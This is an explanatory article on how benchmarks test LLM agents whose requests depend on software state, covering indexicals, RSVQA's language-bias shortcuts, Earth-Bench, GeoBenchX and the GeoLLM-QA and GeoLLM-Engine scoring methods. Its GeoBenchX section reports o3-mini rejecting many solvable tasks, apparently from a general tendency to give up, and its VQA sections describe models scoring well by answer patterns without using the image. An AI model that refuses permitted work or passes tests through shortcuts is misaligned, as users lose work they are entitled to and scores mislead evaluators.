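# Testing LLM agents on interface tasks whose context lies in the system state

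## What does it mean for the context of a request to lie in the system state?

Developers connect large language models to software that the models can operate, such as maps, spreadsheets, web shops and phone apps. Researchers test these systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. In many benchmarks, the wording of a task contains everything the model needs. People using software often say less, because the screen already shows part of what they mean through what is open, selected or zoomed to. Some benchmarks now include these shorter requests.

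*Evaluating Tool-Augmented Agents in Remote Sensing Platforms* (Singh, Fore and Stamoulis, 2024), which introduces the GeoLLM-QA benchmark for satellite-imagery software, provides the standard example. An analyst zooms a map to some area, draws a region on it and asks, "Detect all objects here". Suppose the area is a harbour and the software passes only those four words to the model. The model can't tell where "here" is, which images the analyst has loaded, or what date they are from. The software stores the location as a map position, a zoom level and the corner coordinates of the drawn region. If the analyst pans to an airfield, draws a new region and sends the same four words, the right answer changes from ships to aircraft.

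### The terms, on the map

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, observing and then acting through tools or an interface until it finishes or hits a limit. A model that looks up the map's position, runs a detector there and checks the output is an agent, unlike a chatbot that only replies to the analyst with a paragraph about harbours. The harness is the code that supplies the model with observations, tools, instructions and a step limit. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of an agent tests the model and the harness together.

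An agent acts either through tool calls or through the graphical interface. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. For the analyst, the function might be "detect objects", with the harbour's coordinates and the class "ship" as its arguments. The graphical interface is the windows, menus and buttons that people use, which an agent works with clicks and keystrokes. The choice affects whether the agent has to work out what "here" refers to. A function may need the coordinates as numbers, which the agent then has to find, whereas a Detect button may pick up the drawn region automatically, so the agent can get the right result without working out where the harbour is.

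The system state is everything the software currently holds. Singh and colleagues give the map's position, the loaded database and the visible data as examples for their map platform. A personal computer holds much more state. *OpenGCUA* (2026), which presents an open software stack for agents that operate computers, mentions the files, open tabs, windows and account sessions left by earlier use. Much of this is off screen at any given moment, so an agent's screenshot of the desktop may show an unrelated login page while the product page it needs is in a background tab.

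The starting state is the system state when the agent receives the request. In this example, the harbour is in view, the region is drawn, the imagery is loaded and there are no detections yet. A word's referent is the thing it stands for, so the referent of the analyst's "here" is the area inside the drawn region.

A task is state-dependent if its correct result changes when the starting state changes but the prompt stays the same. Formally, if R(q, s) is the correct result for prompt q from starting state s, the task is state-dependent when R(q, s′) differs from R(q, s) for some other starting state s′. "Result" here means only the part of the outcome that the request concerns. Otherwise every task would qualify, since any stray file present at the start would still be there at the end. The prompt "Detect all ships in the port of Piraeus in the images of 3 May" specifies the place, date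 and object class, so panning the map beforehand does not change what the agent should find.

Researchers usually run such tasks in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software that they can reset, so nobody loses any work if the agent deletes all the map layers. The grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded, need not rely on the agent's own account. In an example from Anthropic, an agent reports that a flight is booked, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader for the harbour task would likewise check that the detections lie inside the drawn region, regardless of how many ships the agent reports.

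### How "here" gets its meaning

Linguists call words such as "here", "this" and "these" deictic, while philosophers mostly call them indexical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* defines an indexical, roughly, as an expression whose reference can shift from context to context. An ambiguous word such as "bank" has a small, fixed number of meanings set by convention, whereas "here" has one meaning and a practically unlimited number of referents.

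The philosopher David Kaplan, whose theory is the starting point for most later work, calls the constant layer a word's character and the varying layer its content. Character is a rule that takes a context, which includes at least a speaker, a time, a place and a possible world, and returns a content. For "here", the rule returns the place of the context. A state-dependent task has the same structure, with the prompt staying constant and the starting state serving as the context.

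An agent that applied Kaplan's rule literally would take "here" to mean the analyst's office. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Indexicals* describe the relevant exception, which Kaplan credits to Michael Bennett, in which someone points at a map and says "Next week, I'll be here". In this use, "here" behaves more like "that", and the speaker's location doesn't determine which place it refers to.

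Philosophers disagree about what determines the reference of a demonstrative such as "that". Kaplan at first emphasised the pointing gesture, but later decided that the speaker's intention determines the reference and the gesture merely makes that intention visible. Howard Wettstein looks instead to the cues that a competent and attentive listener would reasonably take the speaker to be using. Gestures and intentions are both problematic criteria, because a vague wave of the hand takes in many objects and a speaker can have several intentions that turn out to concern different things.

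This dispute matters to benchmark writers because software can store a drawn region but not an intention. The task writer therefore has to adopt something close to Wettstein's view and count as correct whatever a competent listener with access to the state would pick. That is easy enough when a region is drawn. It is harder without one, since the map may show a harbour, a town and open sea, and Kaplan thought that how far "here" extends depends on what the speaker intends.

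"All objects" also depends on the situation, though less obviously. A teacher who says that every student has a pencil means every student in that class. Philosophers call this quantifier-domain restriction, and they disagree about whether the restriction is part of the sentence's meaning or only part of what the speaker uses the sentence to convey. Either way, an agent has to infer the restriction. The analyst presumably wants ships and perhaps vehicles, but not every bollard.

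Other pointing words used with the map work in much the same way. "This layer" refers to the layer the analyst has selected, and "these" refers to a set of highlighted ships. "Them" often refers to something mentioned earlier in the sentence, as in "find the ships and count them", so the agent can identify the referent without access to the system state.

### Put-That-There

Software that accepted such words existed long before language models. *Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980) described a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that let a user seated in front of a wall-sized screen move coloured shapes by talking and pointing. In one demonstration, the shapes were on a map of the Caribbean. The speech recogniser could handle up to five words per sentence, from a vocabulary of 120. A magnetic sensor on a watchband tracked where the user pointed, and a small white cross marked the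 spot on the screen.

When a user says "Create a blue square there", the opening words call a routine that creates shapes. The routine has a shape and a colour but must wait for a position. When the recogniser picks up "there", the program reads the coordinates of the cross and passes them to the routine, which draws the square. Bolt therefore calls "there" a "voice button", and describes pronouns as "temporary variables". A user can say "Move that to the right of the green square" without knowing what "that" is or what it is called. In "Put that there", the words specify little more than the action, and pointing supplies the object and the destination. One use Bolt had in mind was moving ships about a harbour map. In the *Put-that-there* project summary, Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen add that the system could ask the user a spoken question when the input was ambiguous.

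Bolt's group decided in advance which piece of state each pointing word would refer to, so "there" always meant the cursor's position. A language-model agent usually has no such rule. It may have to work out whether the analyst means the visible map area, a drawn region, a selected layer or the list of earlier searches. It also has less timing information. Bolt's system read the pointer's position as each word arrived, so one sentence could refer to two positions, whereas a typed request arrives all at once, with a single starting state.

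*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) brings the idea back to physical space. It tests agents on requests from people wearing smart glasses, such as "find one like this", where "this" is something in the wearer's view. The agent sees the first-person video and has to act on a website, for example by putting the right product in a cart. On the same 200 tasks, six models succeeded 86.1% of the time on average when the prompt spelled out the final requirements in text, and 64.2% when they got the original wording and the recording. All six did worse with the video. The strongest, GPT-6.1 Terra, fell from 94.0% to 84.0%, and Kimi K2.6 fell from 77.5% to 40.5%. These figures should not be applied to the analyst's map, because the context in these tasks is a kitchen or a workbench, and recognising a half-visible packet of tortillas on video is a different job from reading coordinates that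 the software already holds.

### How people phrase requests to a phone

*ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether ordinary users talk to software like the analyst does. The evidence comes from 28 people in China aged 59 to 84. The researchers interviewed them about what they did on their phones, explained what an agent that operates a phone is, and asked what they would want one to do for them, especially where they found the phone difficult. The researchers offered no task list, template or sample wording. They collected 251 instructions and discarded two as invalid.

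The baseline was the 201 instructions of MobileWorld, an existing phone benchmark, translated into the language of the interviews. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, first classified the wording of both sets, and people then checked its work, with an average agreement of 93.10%. The older adults' instructions averaged about 16 in length, against 88 for the benchmark's.

The most relevant category here is what Zhan and colleagues call referential ambiguity, which covers instructions that rely on a word like "this" or "that", such as "Screenshot this page" or "Add this number to the blacklist". It accounts for 32 of the older adults' 249 instructions (12.85%) and none of the baseline instructions. The label makes the speakers sound a little less clear than they were. By the philosophers' distinction, "this page" is indexical rather than ambiguous, and anyone looking at the phone would normally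 know which page was meant.

The researchers also rewrote 100 of the instructions as short, explicit commands and ran two fairly small models, AutoGLM and Qwen3-VL-Flash, on both versions, starting from the same device states.

| Category | What the speaker does | Share of the 249 | Rewritten | AutoGLM successes, before and after | Qwen3-VL-Flash successes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
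| Clear and explicit | States the action directly | 17.67% | 18 | 5, then 9 | 3, then 7 |
| Disfluency or correction | Repeats, hesitates or self-corrects | 12.05% | 12 | 5, then 7 | 0, then 5 |
| Indirect speech | Describes a problem, not an action | 19.28% | 19 | 6, then 12 | 5, then 9 |
| Referential ambiguity | Relies on "this" or "that" | 12.85% | 13 | 5, then 10 | 5, then 7 |
| Under-specification | Gives a clear goal but leaves out details | 38.15% | 38 | 16, then 23 | 10, then 18 |

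Replacing the pointing words seems to have helped, though 13 tasks is a very small number. Instructions that were already clear (first row) gained about as much from rewriting, so some of the improvement probably comes from tidier wording in general and not from naming the referent.

The 12.85% comes from one group of users, and Zhan and colleagues compared their speech with sentences that benchmark designers wrote, so it can't show that older people use pointing words more than anyone else. It may well underestimate how often people use such words, because each instruction counts in only one category, and a request that both contained "this" and lacked a detail could be counted in either. The participants were also describing tasks in an interview, and they might say "this" more often with the page open in front of them. The zero for the baseline is more reliable, and it means that a model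 could do very well on those 201 tasks without ever having to resolve a "this".

### Context in the state, and context that nobody has supplied

Under-specification, the largest category in the table, looks similar to referential ambiguity but requires a different response from the agent. When a user says "Add this number to the blacklist", the number is on the screen, but when a user asks for a taxi without giving a destination, the destination may not be anywhere on the phone. If the phone's calendar shows a hospital appointment in half an hour, though, the destination is arguably in the system state. The agent can't tell from the wording alone which situation it is in, so it has to check the phone.

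Research on coding agents suggests how often an agent could find missing requirements by looking for them. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents, with about 17 user messages each. In 56% of the sessions, human annotators judged that the first instruction didn't cover everything that later proved necessary. They also judged that about 52% of the useful requirements users added later in those sessions could have been inferred from what was already available to the agent.

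In an invented case from the same work, checkout in a web shop keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, with only the response lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The user hasn't mentioned this and may not know it, but it is in the project's records.

Liu and colleagues reached the 52% by counting a requirement as inferable if evidence for it had appeared at any point before the user stated it, including in errors and results produced by the agent's own work. Some of the context was therefore absent from the starting state and arose during the session. The annotators also knew what each user had gone on to ask for, and requirements tend to look more obvious once stated.

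Even so, on these figures the agent could not have inferred nearly half of the useful later requirements. The analyst's request can have the same kind of gap. The drawn region shows what "here" means, but there may be nothing in the software to show whether a half-sunk barge counts as an object, in which case the agent has to ask or guess.

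## How do these tests differ from questions about fixed images?

Most tests of how well models understand satellite imagery use visual question answering (VQA), in which each item is a fixed set of one image, one question and one reference answer. A benchmark writer could turn the analyst's request into such an item by cropping the harbour out of a satellite image, adding the question "How many ships are there?" and storing the answer "14". A model that answers correctly has probably recognised ships, but it hasn't had to find the harbour, load the imagery or run a detector, because the benchmark writer already did that.

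### How to make a million questions

Lobry, Marcos and colleagues (2020) built *RSVQA*, the first question set of this kind for remote sensing, by automatically generating questions and answers from OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers maintain.

1. The researchers cut imagery into small squares. One half of the set has 772 satellite images of the Netherlands, in which a pixel covers 10 metres. The other half has 10,659 aerial images of the north-eastern United States, in which a pixel covers 15 centimetres.
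2. For each question, a program picks a type of object at random, such as a road. It may add a size or shape ("small road") and a position relative to something else ("small road on the left of a water area").
3. The program picks a question type and fills in a template such as "How many ___ are there?" Other types ask whether an object is present, how much area it covers, whether there are more of one thing than another, and whether the scene is rural or urban.
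4. The program looks up the matching objects that OpenStreetMap records inside the image's footprint, then counts them, adds up their areas or compares them. The result becomes the stored answer.
5. At test time, the model sees the image and the question and picks one of the possible answers. The grader checks whether it is the stored one.

Nobody has to look at an image to write a question or an answer, so the set could grow to 77,232 questions for the Dutch images and 1,066,316 for the American ones. Relying on map data also introduces errors. OpenStreetMap omits some buildings and misplaces others, and Lobry and colleagues couldn't match its dates to those of the imagery, so the stored answer may count a building that didn't exist when the picture was taken. For one Dutch image, the map data gave a count of 17,139 objects in a picture of only 65,536 pixels. The researchers therefore sorted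 counts for the Dutch images into five ranges, from "0" to "more than 1000", which left the model with nine possible answers in total.

Later datasets vary in how they score answers. Multiple-choice datasets check which option the model picked, while those with free-form answers need a measure of how closely the model's text matches the stored answer.

Questions about fixed images measure perception well. Every model gets exactly the same input, there is no software to run, and the results show which visual skills are weak. On the Dutch images, the model that Lobry and colleagues trained correctly answered 87.46% of questions about whether something was present, but only 67.01% of counting questions. On the aerial images, its overall accuracy fell from 83.23% in areas like those it had trained on to 78.23% in Philadelphia, which was not in its training data. These results are also relevant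 to agents, because an agent that maps ships needs either its own perception or that of a detector it calls.

### Answering without looking

A model can score well on questions about fixed images while making little use of the image. Lobry and colleagues checked for this by pairing each test question with a randomly chosen image. Accuracy on the Dutch set fell only from 79.08% to 73.78%. Some of the remaining accuracy is luck, since two random images of the Netherlands will often both contain a road, and "yes" is then right for either. Even so, a drop of about five points is very small for a test of vision.

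In *The curse of language biases in remote sensing VQA*, Chappuis, Walt and colleagues (2023) calculated how well a model could score using only patterns in the question set. Always giving the most common answer for each question type scores 57.49% on the Dutch set, whereas their best model scored 84.90%. The gap shrinks to two percentage points for questions about presence, where giving the most common answer for the object and attribute named in the question would score 89.04%, compared with 91.04% for the best model, which had the image.

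They suggest reporting the share of the possible improvement that a model achieves over such a floor:

improvement = (accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

An accuracy of 84.90% becomes an improvement of 64.48% when the floor is 57.49%. When the researchers instead used accuracy on randomly swapped images as the floor, the same formula gave 56.36%, which implies that their best model scored about 65% on the wrong images. This model therefore relied on the picture considerably more than the 2020 one did. But when they used photo-editing software to add or remove a large patch of forest in two images and asked whether forest was present, none of their models changed its answer.

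Chappuis and colleagues blame both the templates and geography. Templates produce a narrow range of questions, so a model can learn the usual answer to each wording. In FloodNet, a hurricane-damage dataset whose questions have only 15 different phrasings, giving the most common answer to each phrasing scores about 65%. Geography contributes because most things are absent from most places, so "no" and "0" are safe guesses.

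These were small models trained on the question sets themselves. Today's general-purpose language models can find shortcuts without such training, especially when the prompt includes the answer options. *A Benchmark for Ultra-High-Resolution Remote Sensing MLLMs* (Dang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports results on the reasoning questions from XLRS-Bench, a multiple-choice set built on very large images. Qwen3-8B, a small model given only the text, scored 51.6%, while GPT-4o, which also received the images, scored 45.2%.

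This comparison is striking, but it involves two different models. Testing GPT-4o without the images would have been a better control, and GPT-4o's low score may partly reflect trouble with images of about 8,500 pixels a side. The comparison does show that a score of 50% on those questions isn't evidence that a model can see the images. Dang and colleagues suggest having text-only models attempt every question, then removing or rewriting the ones they can answer. Shortcuts are therefore a fault of particular question sets, and a careful writer can remove most of them.

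### What even a good question set leaves out

Suppose a question set had no shortcuts at all. It would still test only a fraction of what the analyst wants done.

Questions about fixed images also depend on context. "How many buildings are there?" has no answer until someone specifies the image, and a different image may well change the answer. In that sense, the image does the same job as the place and time in Kaplan's account of "here". But the item supplies exactly one image, so "there" can only refer to that image. On the analyst's map, "here" has several possible referents, and the agent has to find out that they exist before it can choose between them.

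The agent may also have to find the imagery. A mapping platform can hold many collections from different sensors and dates, and picking the wrong one gives a wrong answer even if the detector works perfectly. The agent then has to call the detector with the right area and object class. The analyst wants the detections on the map, so an agent that replies "14 ships" and leaves the map empty has not done the job, although it would get full marks on the VQA item. It would get full marks there even if it had also deleted a layer on the way.

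Some of RSVQA's gaps come from its data source, not its format. OpenStreetMap mostly supplied data on static things such as roads and buildings, so RSVQA couldn't include questions about the ships in the harbour. Lobry and colleagues say that questions about moving objects would need other data. A later dataset, RSIVQA, does include questions about how many ships are in a picture.

Singh, Fore and Stamoulis (2024) argue against single questions in *GeoLLM-Engine*, which presents their second benchmark after GeoLLM-QA. They compare it with 16 earlier datasets and systems. By their count, each of the 16 has about one task per query, while theirs has 5.23. They also mark all 16 as lacking any check of functional correctness, meaning whether the agent's actions did what the user wanted.

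Singh and colleagues drew up this table using criteria that suit their own design, and some of its entries look wrong. The RSVQA row swaps its counts, listing 1,066,316 images and 10,659 queries. Their own row lists 521,868 queries, but elsewhere they describe 100,000 prompts that cover about half a million tasks. Several of the 16 are models or training datasets that weren't built to test agents. The broad contrast still holds, because a templated question about one image is a single task.

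The figure of 5.23, however, measures how much work a prompt requires, not how much information it leaves out. In one GeoLLM-Engine example, the user asks for all golf-course images in a named dataset between January 2015 and May 2016. An agent needs several tool calls to load, filter and plot those images, but the prompt already specifies the dataset, object class and dates. A benchmark can therefore require long chains of tool calls even if none of its prompts contain words like "here", whose meaning depends on the system state.

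### Many steps, with the data supplied

Several newer benchmarks do require such chains. *ThinkGeo* (Shabbir, Munir and colleagues, 2025) stays closest to the VQA format. It has 436 tasks about 311 satellite and aerial images, and gives agents 14 tools, including an object detector, a calculator and a tool that draws boxes. The prompts don't mention the tools, so the agent has to work out, for example, that measuring the distance between two objects means locating both, computing the gap in pixels and converting it to metres. Most tasks need between two and five tools. But each query comes with its images, so the agent doesn't have to find them.

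*Earth-Agent* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents Earth-Bench, a larger test of this kind, with 248 questions over 13,729 images, 104 tools and an average of 5.4 steps per question. One question asks for the difference in area between the harbours in two images, and states how much ground a pixel covers in each. In the reference solution, the agent lists the files, detects the harbours, outlines them with a second model, calculates the two areas and subtracts one from the other. The researchers prepared a folder for each question and tell the agent which one to open, so it doesn't have to search for the data.

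GPT-5 did best of the 13 models, getting 65.99% of final answers correct. Feng and colleagues also ran a version of the blind test by taking the tools away, and six models averaged about 37%. The published examples have four answer options, so random guessing would give about 25%, and the wording seems to help a little. The tools clearly matter here, much more than the image did for questions about presence in RSVQA.

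Earth-Bench includes a second version of every prompt that also describes how to solve the task. With these longer prompts, nearly all the models got better at choosing tools, but their answers didn't reliably improve. Accuracy rose for seven models and fell for five, including GPT-5, which dropped to 62.35%. In ElderBench, by contrast, both models completed more tasks after the researchers rewrote the phone users' requests. Those rewrites stated more clearly what the user wanted, whereas the longer Earth-Bench prompts add a method to a request that was already complete.

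Feng and colleagues sorted the errors of four models into types. GPT-5 made the most errors, mainly by passing invalid parameters to tools, but still had the best accuracy. It presumably recovered from many of them, since it used over twice as many tool calls as the expert solutions. For the other three, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Max, nearly 60% of errors were calling nonexistent tools, opening nonexistent files, or continuing until they hit the step limit. Inventing a file name is about the closest error in Earth-Bench to failing to read the system state, and the agent could avoid it by listing the folder. On ordinary colour images, agents sometimes chose the same tools as the experts but still got a wrong answer because the detector had made a mistake.

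*GeoBenchX* (Krechetova and Kochedykov, 2025) leaves more of the search to the agent. Its 202 tasks resemble questions someone preparing a report might ask, such as "How many people live within 1 km from a railway in Bangladesh?" The agent has 23 tools and 50 stored datasets, and has to pick the datasets it needs from lists of short titles. The choice is narrow, because the prompt specifies the place and the titles describe what each dataset contains.

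Nearly half the tasks (98) cannot be solved with the tools and data provided, and the correct response is to call a function that rejects the task. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best of seven models on the solvable tasks, matching a reference solution on 53%, but it rejected only 37% of the unsolvable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini rejected 76% of the unsolvable tasks but solved only 21% of the others, so much of its apparent caution may have been a general tendency to give up. Common errors included confusing a shape's centre point with the shape itself and relying on out-of-date knowledge, such as which countries belong to BRICS.

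The unsolvable tasks in GeoBenchX come close to depending on the system state, because adding the missing dataset could make a map the correct response to the same prompt instead of a rejection. GeoBenchX doesn't test this, since every task starts with the same 50 datasets. Running the same prompt with and without the dataset would show whether a model had checked what was available or had rejected the request because it sounded difficult.

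GeoAgentBench (53 tasks, 117 tools) and *GISAgentBench* (2026; 349 tasks, 128 functions) also require many steps but supply the data or name it in the prompt. GISAgentBench takes its tasks from people who work with geographic information systems, professional software for map analysis, and tests six models with identical settings.

Supplying the data is justified because, when an agent fails an Earth-Bench question, the researchers know that it had the right files and can look for the cause in its analysis. Tests that make the agent fetch data from a large archive mix several difficulties. UnivEARTH, for example, requires a model to write code for Google Earth Engine, an online store of satellite data. Shabbir and colleagues report that over 58% of the programs failed to run and that the best agents answered only about a third of the questions. It is hard to tell from those numbers how often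 the agents had trouble finding the data and how often they just wrote faulty code.

The scores also come from old models. GPT-5 is the newest one mentioned above, and GeoBenchX tested models from early 2025 or before. The scores are therefore better evidence of what the tasks require than of what agents can do today.

EO-Gym (2026) is an executable environment for Earth-observation agents. The agent's calls run and return results, so one action can affect the next, as on the analyst's map. Its tasks aren't necessarily state-dependent, since the prompts may still specify the place, date and data.

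The table below compares the designs on this point. In the last column, the images or datasets stay the same and only the rest of the starting state changes, such as the map view or the selection. Otherwise every entry in that column would be "yes", because replacing an image can change the answer to any question about it.

| Test | Who supplies the data? | Does the state change? | Would another starting state change the answer? |
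|---|---|---|---|
| RSVQA | The benchmark, as one image per question | No | No |
| ThinkGeo | The benchmark, as images with each query | A little, when a tool draws on an image | No |
| Earth-Bench | The benchmark, as a folder for each question | Yes, the tools write intermediate files | No |
| GeoBenchX | The agent picks from 50 stored datasets | Yes, the agent creates tables and maps | No |
| GeoLLM-Engine | The agent loads it, often from a dataset named in the prompt | Yes, including the map view and open web pages | For some prompts, such as those about detections already on the map |
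| "Detect all objects here" | The analyst has already loaded it | Yes, detections appear on the map | Yes |

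## How did GeoLLM-QA and GeoLLM-Engine turn a live map platform into a benchmark?

The analyst's "here" is meaningful only if there is a working map. In 2024, Singh, Fore and Stamoulis, researchers at Microsoft, published GeoLLM-QA and GeoLLM-Engine, two benchmarks that include one.

The smaller benchmark, GeoLLM-QA, runs in a web application that the group built from open-source software. It gives the agent 117 tools, including some for controlling the map and others for searching stored text. Its images, about 5,000 optical and radar images from the public datasets xView1, xView3 and DOTA-v2.0, have labelled objects in 80 categories. They also have dates and coordinates, so a request can select images by time and place.

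### A task in four parts

Singh and colleagues write each task as {q, T, r, S}:

- q is the user's prompt.
- T is the sequence of tool calls t₁, t₂ and so on, each made up of a tool's name and its arguments.
- r is the agent's text reply.
- S is the final state of the platform, such as the map's position, the loaded database and the visible data.

One of their prompts is a request to find fishing vessels in xView3 images around Ancona, an Italian port, using the YOLO detector, and plot them on the map. T would be something like loading the xView3 images, keeping those around Ancona, running YOLO to detect fishing vessels and plotting the detections. The reply r might be a sentence with the number of vessels, and S is the map with the vessels on it.

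A question about a fixed image has a prompt and a reply but no T or S. Storing S lets the grader pass an agent that produced the right map through an unusual series of steps.

### Detectors that never miss a ship

GeoLLM-QA uses simulated detectors, which it calls "oracle" detectors. When the agent picks a set of images and asks for airplanes, the platform returns the airplanes that human annotators had already labelled in the dataset.

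GeoLLM-QA uses a perfect detector to separate detector errors from agent errors. If a real detector missed three ships in the harbour, the final map would be wrong even if the agent had done everything right. With a perfect detector, a ship can be missing only because the agent chose the wrong images or asked for the wrong class. However, this means GeoLLM-QA can't test whether an agent notices a bad detection, and detector mistakes did lead agents to wrong answers in Earth-Bench.

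GeoLLM-QA also reports recall, the share of the expected detections that the agent returned. Recall doesn't penalise extra detections. An agent that doesn't narrow the search to Ancona and detects every fishing vessel in the dataset still gets 100% recall, because it has found all the ones near Ancona. This may partly explain why recall tracked success so poorly. In one configuration, GPT-4 Turbo had a recall of 96.73% but completed only 33.39% of the tasks. GeoLLM-Engine later switched to the F1 score, which does penalise extra detections.

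### From 25 templates to 1,000 tasks

GPT-4 wrote most of the benchmark, with people supervising.

1. The researchers chose 25 template questions covering jobs such as detecting objects and finding changes between dates. GPT-4 attempted each one, and a person marked the attempts with feedback buttons. Earlier attempts, good and bad, went into the next prompt as examples.
2. GPT-4 wrote variations on each template. Its instructions described the databases and listed the valid object categories, so it could combine real ones.
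3. GPT-4 solved the new questions with the platform's tools, using the solutions to similar questions as a guide. People oversaw the results.

That is an average of 40 tasks per template. An earlier abstract by Singh and colleagues, which called the benchmark Geo-ToolQA, described only 500 tasks, and doubling that number takes little work with a method like this. The variations differ less than a reader might expect from the total. One "paraphrase" of the Ancona prompt asks for yachts in xView1 images around Barbados, with the RetinaNet detector. Every detail of the request is different, but the sequence of steps is much the same.

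One task in ten has a false premise. The published example is a request to use "NoNet" to find Zeppelins in images around the mythical city of Atlantis. The detector, the object class and the place are all bogus, and a good agent should notice at least one of these problems before plotting anything. The researchers included such prompts because earlier work had found that models struggle with requests that look genuine but are factually wrong. They don't report a separate score for these prompts, so readers can't tell how often GPT-4 Turbo acted on a false premise.

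The Atlantis prompt has a false premise, so it is faulty whatever the map shows, whereas "Detect all objects here" only lacks context and is a valid request once the analyst has drawn a region.

### Nearly every call right, most tasks wrong

GeoLLM-QA has two main scores. The success rate is the share of tasks whose final state matches the reference state. The correctness ratio grades the tool calls. The grader compares the agent's calls with the reference calls and counts errors, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, passing a wrong argument, using the wrong data or leaving out a necessary call. Then

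correctness = max(0, 1 − errors / reference calls)

Suppose the harbour task has five reference calls: load the images, keep those of the harbour, keep those from May, detect ships and plot them. An agent that forgets the date filter but makes the other four calls correctly has one error, so its correctness is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. But the task fails, because the map shows ships from every month. Another agent makes all five calls and adds an unnecessary document lookup. It also gets 0.8, but it succeeds, because the extra call doesn't change the map. The "max" only keeps correctness from going below zero when an agent makes more errors than there are reference calls.

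The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo with three prompting methods, each with and without worked examples. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before acting. In ReAct, it alternates between reasoning and tool calls, reading each result as it goes. In Chameleon, it first plans which tools to use. Chameleon did worst. With the other two methods, GPT-4 Turbo scored about 95% on correctness but completed only 33 to 35% of the tasks.

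Compounding of small errors could explain the low success rate. If each call has a 95% chance of being right and one wrong call ruins the task, a task with n calls succeeds with probability 0.95ⁿ. This is about 0.66 for eight calls, nearly twice the actual success rate, and falls to about a third at 20 calls. The researchers don't report how many calls the tasks take, but we can test the explanation against the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which attempted the same tasks. The table shows how many calls the tasks would have to take for compounding to produce each model's success rate.

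| Prompting method | GPT-3.5 Turbo: correctness, success | Calls per task needed | GPT-4 Turbo: correctness, success | Calls per task needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, no examples | 80.67%, 30.74% | 5.5 | 94.59%, 34.99% | 18.9 |
| Chain-of-thought, with examples | 89.55%, 31.65% | 10.4 | 94.93%, 33.35% | 21.1 |
| ReAct, no examples | 86.26%, 30.70% | 8.0 | 94.85%, 33.52% | 20.7 |
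| ReAct, with examples | 89.35%, 32.95% | 9.9 | 94.98%, 33.39% | 21.3 |

The same tasks can't take five or six calls for one model and 19 for the other. If they took 5.5 calls, GPT-4 Turbo should have completed about 74% of them in the first row, and if they took 19, GPT-3.5 Turbo should have completed fewer than 2%.

This calculation unrealistically assumes that errors are independent and that all tasks are equally long. A cruder count avoids both assumptions. If tasks average eight calls, GPT-4 Turbo makes about 43 errors per 100 tasks at the error rate in the first row, but it fails 65 of them. Even if each error ruined a different task, 22 failures would involve no wrong call. Wrong calls could account for every failure only if tasks averaged at least 12 calls. That seems unlikely, since GeoLLM-Engine's prompts average about five calls, and agents used far more text per task there than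 on GeoLLM-QA.

So compounding probably explains some of the gap, but many tasks seem to have failed for some reason other than bad tool calls. The researchers don't identify it. Their error breakdown covers only the calls, and more than half of those errors are omitted calls. Without the individual runs we can only guess at the cause, but the reference state may have been wrong, or the comparison too strict, for whole templates at a time. That would fit the table, where success stays between 31 and 35% while correctness ranges from 81 to 95%.

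### Letting GPT-4 vote on the answers

People had to guide GPT-4 through the templates for GeoLLM-QA, and the researchers name this as their main bottleneck. Singh and colleagues designed GeoLLM-Engine to need people only at the start. It has 174 tools and 1,149,612 images from seven datasets. Its tasks include map work, web searches and questions about documents.

1. Team members wrote 250 queries that between them use every tool, and marked which of GPT-4 Turbo's solutions were correct.
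2. A program extracted the tool calls from those solutions as templates. A model can refill a template, for example by turning a call that zooms to one city into a call that zooms to Vienna.
3. GPT-4 Turbo received all the templates, the 250 solved queries and the categories, coordinates and dates of 1,000 random database entries. It then wrote a new prompt and a solution.
4. It solved its own prompt ten times, and the platform ran all ten solutions. If nine of them ended in the same state, that state became the ground truth.

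The last step relies on the platform being deterministic. The same calls, made in the same order from the same starting state S₀, must reach the same final state S*. The grader can then run an agent's calls and the reference calls from S₀ and compare the results. Without determinism, ten identical solutions might end in ten different states, which would make the vote meaningless.

Singh and colleagues take this property from WebArena, an earlier benchmark of web tasks, and do not test it on their own platform. The assumption is reasonable for loading a fixed dataset or moving a map, but more doubtful for the web tools. One sample prompt asks the agent to search Google for a phrase, and the results can change from one week to the next.

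Agreement between solutions also doesn't guarantee that they are correct, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Nine matching solutions would be strong evidence if GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes were random. The researchers point out that "all car detections in Madrid" may or may not include the suburbs. If GPT-4 Turbo leaves out the suburbs in all ten solutions, that becomes the ground truth, and an agent that includes them fails unless the grader allows some margin of error.

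The vote protects the ground truth, but it also makes the benchmark easier by removing most of the tasks that GPT-4 Turbo finds hard. Suppose the model's attempts are independent. If it reaches the right state on 95% of attempts at a prompt, the chance that at least nine of ten attempts do so is 91%. That chance falls to 38% for a prompt it solves 80% of the time, and to about 1% for one it solves half the time.

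### What the agents scored

The best configuration, GPT-4 Turbo with ReAct and worked examples, completed 81.11% of GeoLLM-Engine's tasks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 73.47% with the same prompting. GPT-4 Turbo failed nearly a fifth of the tasks even though the benchmark was built from tasks it had already solved consistently. It had more help when it was solving them for the ground truth, when it was given every tool template and 250 solved queries. The tested agents were given a few examples at most.

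Compounding errors are a much better explanation here. Agents completed over 95% of the tasks that needed a single call but under 70% of those that needed more than eight, with some agents below 27%. If each call has a 95% chance of succeeding, the chance that eight calls all succeed is 66%. For a prompt that needs the average number of calls, it is about 76%, close to the 77.35% that GPT-4 Turbo scored with chain-of-thought prompting and no examples.

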